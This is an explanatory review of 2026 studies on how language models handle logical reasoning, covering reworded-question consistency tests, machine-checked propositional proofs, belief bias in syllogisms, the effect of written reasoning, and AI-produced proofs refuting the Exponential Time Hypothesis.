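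These problems don't necessarily require a chain of inferences. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one comparison. If that comparison puts Amy in front of someone, then Amy is first in line, and a model that has noticed this can ignore everything else. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Success therefore doesn't show that a model can chain a thousand comparisons, and failure doesn't show that it can't, because the model may have had trouble finding the relevant sentence. (The sample problem they print has one comparison the wrong way round, which leaves it without a definite answer. This is probably an isolated slip, since GPT-4.1 got both versions right for 97% of the four-person problems.)

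They also ran something close to a held-out test by training Qwen3.5-9B further on other relations but not on "in front of". After training on correct answers, the model scored 100% on the relations it had practised, but its score on "in front of" barely changed, at 56.4%. This shows that a perfect score on practised vocabulary can come with almost no transfer, much as it did for the small networks of the 2010s. They then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher reward. The reward was higher for correct answers that agreed across versions. This raised the score on "in front of" to 81.2%, although the model still did badly on long lines. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't show that one is better in general.

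### Rewording a question without changing its logic

The change from "in front of" to "behind" is a very simple rewording. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, used the laws of logic to produce many others. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which testers check whether answers to related questions fit together, so they don't need to know the right answer to either one. One of their examples has these premises and conclusion:

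- All social media applications have chat features or video features.
- TikTok is a social media application.
- Conclusion: TikTok has chat features or video features.

The conclusion follows. The first premise has the form "if S, then C or V", where S stands for being a social media application, C for having chat features and V for having video features. This premise is false only when S is true and "C or V" is false. We can replace it with "not S, or C or V", which is false in exactly the same case. In English, every application either isn't a social media application or has chat features or video features. The new premise is clumsier, but the conclusion still follows in the same way.

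The researchers applied 20 kinds of change to problems from three existing collections and tested 3,091 pairs in May 2026. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek Chat, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner changed their answers on 21% to 29% of the pairs. GPT-5.2 got 73.3% of the original problems right but only 56.8% of the pairs.

| What changed | Example | Pairs with different answers (average) |
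|---|---|---|
| Premises as a whole | reorder or repeat them | 16.3% |
| One formula | "if S, then C or V" becomes "not S, or C or V" | 24.8% |
| Names and properties | "chat features" becomes "property Q" | 33.1% |
| Conclusion | add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

The 33.1% for changed names is the most informative result, because property names should make no difference to someone who follows the argument's form. The 33.8% for changed conclusions is harder to interpret. Adding a false alternative to a conclusion doesn't change its truth value, but a model that uses only the premises could reasonably change its answer from "false" to "unknown", because the premises don't mention arithmetic.

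Zhou and colleagues checked 360 of the inconsistent pairs and attributed only five to a faulty rewording or a misread answer. But GPT-5.4 screened the rewordings first, and people reviewed only the 54 cases it flagged, so the true number could be higher.

In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, published in February 2026, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues reworded questions about logic, family relations, number series and directions to make 1,108 harder versions. They report an average drop of 28.8% across six models. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. The 28.8% figure matches the average for four of the models, and including the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would raise it to about 34%.

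Only 272 of the questions test deduction from stated premises. Without worked examples or a request to reason step by step, the models scored as follows on those:

| Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 61% |

GPT-5 scored highest on the original questions and lowest on the reworded ones. We might expect this if some rewordings changed the meaning, because a model that followed the new text exactly would lose marks.

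At least some of the rewordings changed the logic of the problem. In one original problem, any game that sells more than a million copies gets into the Top 10. The Legend of Zelda sold more than a million, so it is in the Top 10. In the reworded version, selling a million copies "is a necessity for it not to be excluded" from the list. This reverses the rule, so every Top 10 game must have sold a million copies, but a game that sold a million may still have missed the list. GPT-5 gave this explanation and answered that the conclusion doesn't follow, but Borah and colleagues counted the answer as an error.

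Of the four GPT-5 errors that the paper prints, two more involve flawed rewordings. In a family puzzle, the new wording moves the relationship down a generation, so GPT-5's answer of "son" is correct and the expected answer, "brother", is wrong. In a puzzle about two walkers, the new version leaves out that they set off in opposite directions. In the fourth, the only clear mistake, GPT-5 worked out the missing number in a series but then gave a different one.

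Borah and colleagues had two people check every rewording, and two undergraduates scored up to 99% on both versions. But people who know the intended answer can easily miss a reversed condition, and four published errors are too few to estimate how many questions are faulty. The 28.8% drop is therefore weak evidence about logic, especially since it includes number series in which a code replaces the digits.

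The study also argues that the models relied on memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, a method for detecting memorised text gave higher readings for the reworded questions than for the originals. But the researchers had only just written the rewordings, so the model can't have memorised them. The method must have detected something else, perhaps their unusual style.

### Proofs that a program can check

A model that has to write a proof can't succeed by guessing between "yes" and "no". In May 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou published results for 24 models on proofs in propositional logic. The models wrote in a small formal language that the prompt explained in a few pages, and a program checked every step. One set contained 400 fairly simple problems, three-quarters of which had at most three variables.

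The researchers scored each proof with two checkers. The strict one rejected any proof with an error, while the lenient one repaired small slips, such as a missing bracket or "B and A" in place of "A and B", and then looked for the first serious mistake.

| Model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% |
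| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy and then failed on notation. The language groups "A & B & C" as "A & (B & C)", but Gemini gave the left part as "A & B" instead of A, and the strict checker rejected the proof at that line. Other errors were logical. Grok-4, for instance, tried to apply modus tollens, which infers "not B" from "if B, then A" and "not A". It had "not B" instead of "not A", and nothing about A follows from that.

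The lenient score better reflects whether the model found a valid argument, while the strict score also measures how carefully it followed unfamiliar instructions. The best models nearly mastered these problems by either measure, but the problems are small. Three variables allow only eight combinations of true and false, and for nine problems in ten, some model found a correct proof of 36 lines or fewer. On a harder set, o3 solved 22% and o4-mini 6%, and no model solved the most difficult tasks. These scores may be out of date because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

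Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote an invalid step in a proof and then correctly rejected the same step when asked about it separately. Even the best models did this. These errors suggest that a model can know a rule and still not apply it reliably during a longer task.

### When a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion

The formal proofs use letters, so beliefs about the world can't interfere as they can when an argument uses ordinary words. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid, though its conclusion is false. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. People often judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

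Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The study first appeared in December 2025. It measured bias by subtracting a model's accuracy when logic and belief conflict from its accuracy when they agree:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 0.8 |
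| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 1.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 |

The four best models had under two points of bias and made almost no errors. For these syllogisms, at least, their knowledge of whales and roses made almost no difference to their answers.

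The 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B probably don't measure belief bias. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words, as in "all blargs are zimons", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. This puts 64 invalid arguments in the group where logic and belief agree and only 20 in the group where they conflict. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, for a bias score of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. It also gave the same answer to 92% of the syllogisms when nonsense words replaced the real ones, which would be surprising if belief were driving its answers. Gemma 3 27B instead accepted most arguments, which could explain its negative score.

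Without the nonsense half, a program that always answers "invalid" would show only five points of bias, so we could judge the weaker models much better if scores for the meaningful syllogisms were published separately.

A contest held in 2026 built belief bias into its scoring. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula, in which the content effect measures how much believability influences the answers:

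score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

An entry keeps its full accuracy only if the content effect is zero. Some teams made their systems' verdicts independent of belief by not letting the language model judge validity. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system in which the model only translates the sentences into formulas, and Prover9 decides whether the conclusion follows. This is a sensible way to build a reliable system, but its score provides little evidence of whether the language model can reason.

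### What writing out the reasoning changes

The best evidence comes from comparing one model with itself. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 the problems about people in a line at four levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
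| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

With up to 1,024 people, written-out reasoning almost eliminated the errors. With 2,048 people, the model did much worse on reworded problems, even at high effort and with room left to write.

The two tests differ in which sentences the program reworded, as well as in the length of the line. In the shorter lines, it reworded only sentences about the back of the line, so the sentence about the person at the front usually kept its original form. With 2,048 people, it reworded sentences throughout the line at random. GPT-5.4 may have relied partly on the unchanged sentence in the shorter lines, in which case the near-perfect scores would overstate how well it handles rewording.

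Reasoning before answering also seems to help with if-then rules. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, on rules with invented words. It got both versions of a problem right 79.5% of the time with four rules but only 37.0% with 32, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When GPT-5 could reason first, it solved all the SimpleLogic problems that Roy and colleagues gave it. The two sets of problems differ, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

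Simply asking a model to think step by step has less consistent effects. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, this request made DeepSeek Reasoner change its answer more often between equivalent problems:

| Result for each pair | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.9% | 56.7% |
| Different answers | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 29.4% | 13.9% |

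The table shows that with longer reasoning, the model got more pairs right and far fewer pairs wrong in the same way. Part of the new inconsistency therefore probably comes from pairs in which it used to get both versions wrong and now gets one right. This is a milder conclusion than that of Zhou and colleagues, who suggest that longer reasoning makes the models less stable. Worked examples further raised the share of pairs with two right answers, to 69.8%.

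The evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces belief bias is also mixed. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning often ended with the same biased answer, after steps that only seemed logical. For example, one model's reasoning confused an argument's validity with the fact that birds aren't cows. Poddar and colleagues found no clear effect, but their prompt asked the models both to think step by step and to respond with exactly one word, which left little room for written reasoning.

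### Textbook logic and everyday inference

Training a model to reason can also change which standard of inference it follows. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compared seven open models in October 2026. Four were reasoning models (two sizes of gpt-oss, Olmo 3.1 Think and Qwen3 Thinking) and three were not (Llama 3.3, Olmo 3.1 Instruct and Qwen3 Instruct). The test had 200 items, 20 for each of ten patterns, including these:

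| Inference | Valid in standard logic? | Acceptable in everyday life? |
|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the ground gets wet. It's raining, so the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes |
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there's a blue car outside. | Yes | No |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | No | Yes |
| It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining. | No | No |

The inference about the blue car is valid for the same reason the TikTok rewording works. "2 + 2 is 5" is never true, so an "if" statement that begins with it can't be false, whatever follows.

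The reasoning models were nearly perfect when textbook logic and everyday judgement agreed. When the two differed, these models tended to follow the textbook, and they accepted inferences like the one about the car almost every time. The other models, when asked to reason step by step, were often closer to everyday judgement, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly, while telling them to use formal logic worked well.

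Ozeki and colleagues describe this as a weakness because they treat everyday judgement as the main target. As evidence of logical inference, it looks more like a success, since the models applied a rule that most people find absurd. Applying textbook rules regardless of context would still cause trouble in conversation. For example, someone who is told "you may have cake or fruit" can reasonably complain if they are then refused the cake.

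The researchers assigned the everyday labels themselves, based on work in philosophy and linguistics. Testing ordinary speakers on the same 200 items would show how closely those labels match what people accept. It would also help explain why every model disagreed with the labels more than half the time on some patterns, such as inferring "it might not be raining" from "it might be raining".

### Computer-checked proofs of new theorems

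While these studies tested models on short problems, AI systems began to settle major open questions in mathematics and computer science. One of them concerned satisfiability, the task that several of the networks described earlier were trained on. In 3-SAT, one version of this task, a formula is a list of conditions, each joining at most three variables or negated variables with "or". Trying every assignment for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth, and many other results depended on it.

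On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

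These results show that AI systems can produce valid deductions far beyond anything the tests above require. Memorisation can't explain the results, because no earlier proof existed. The kind of shortcut that helps a network choose between "entailment" and "neutral" can't explain them either, because every step of a proof has to be correct.

A proof checker lets researchers keep a model's successes and discard its failures, so a published proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. Suppose a system produced a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. After 500 independent attempts, it would have a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and the checker would identify it. A person who asks a model whether one sentence follows from another gets one answer and usually has no checker. We can't use the published proof to estimate how often that answer would be wrong.

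If a system wrote a 10,000-step proof with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and never corrected a mistake, it would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. A system that regularly produces long proofs must therefore be extremely accurate at each step or good at finding and fixing its mistakes. Without the chance to fix them, it could still be much less accurate, and GPT-5.4's scores with and without written reasoning show how large such a difference can be.

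Lean also checks only the text of a proof, which doesn't show how the model produced it. A model might reach a valid step by representing the logical structure and applying a rule to it, or by proposing many plausible steps and keeping one that passes a check. Interventions could distinguish the two, but researchers have so far applied them to much simpler inferences.
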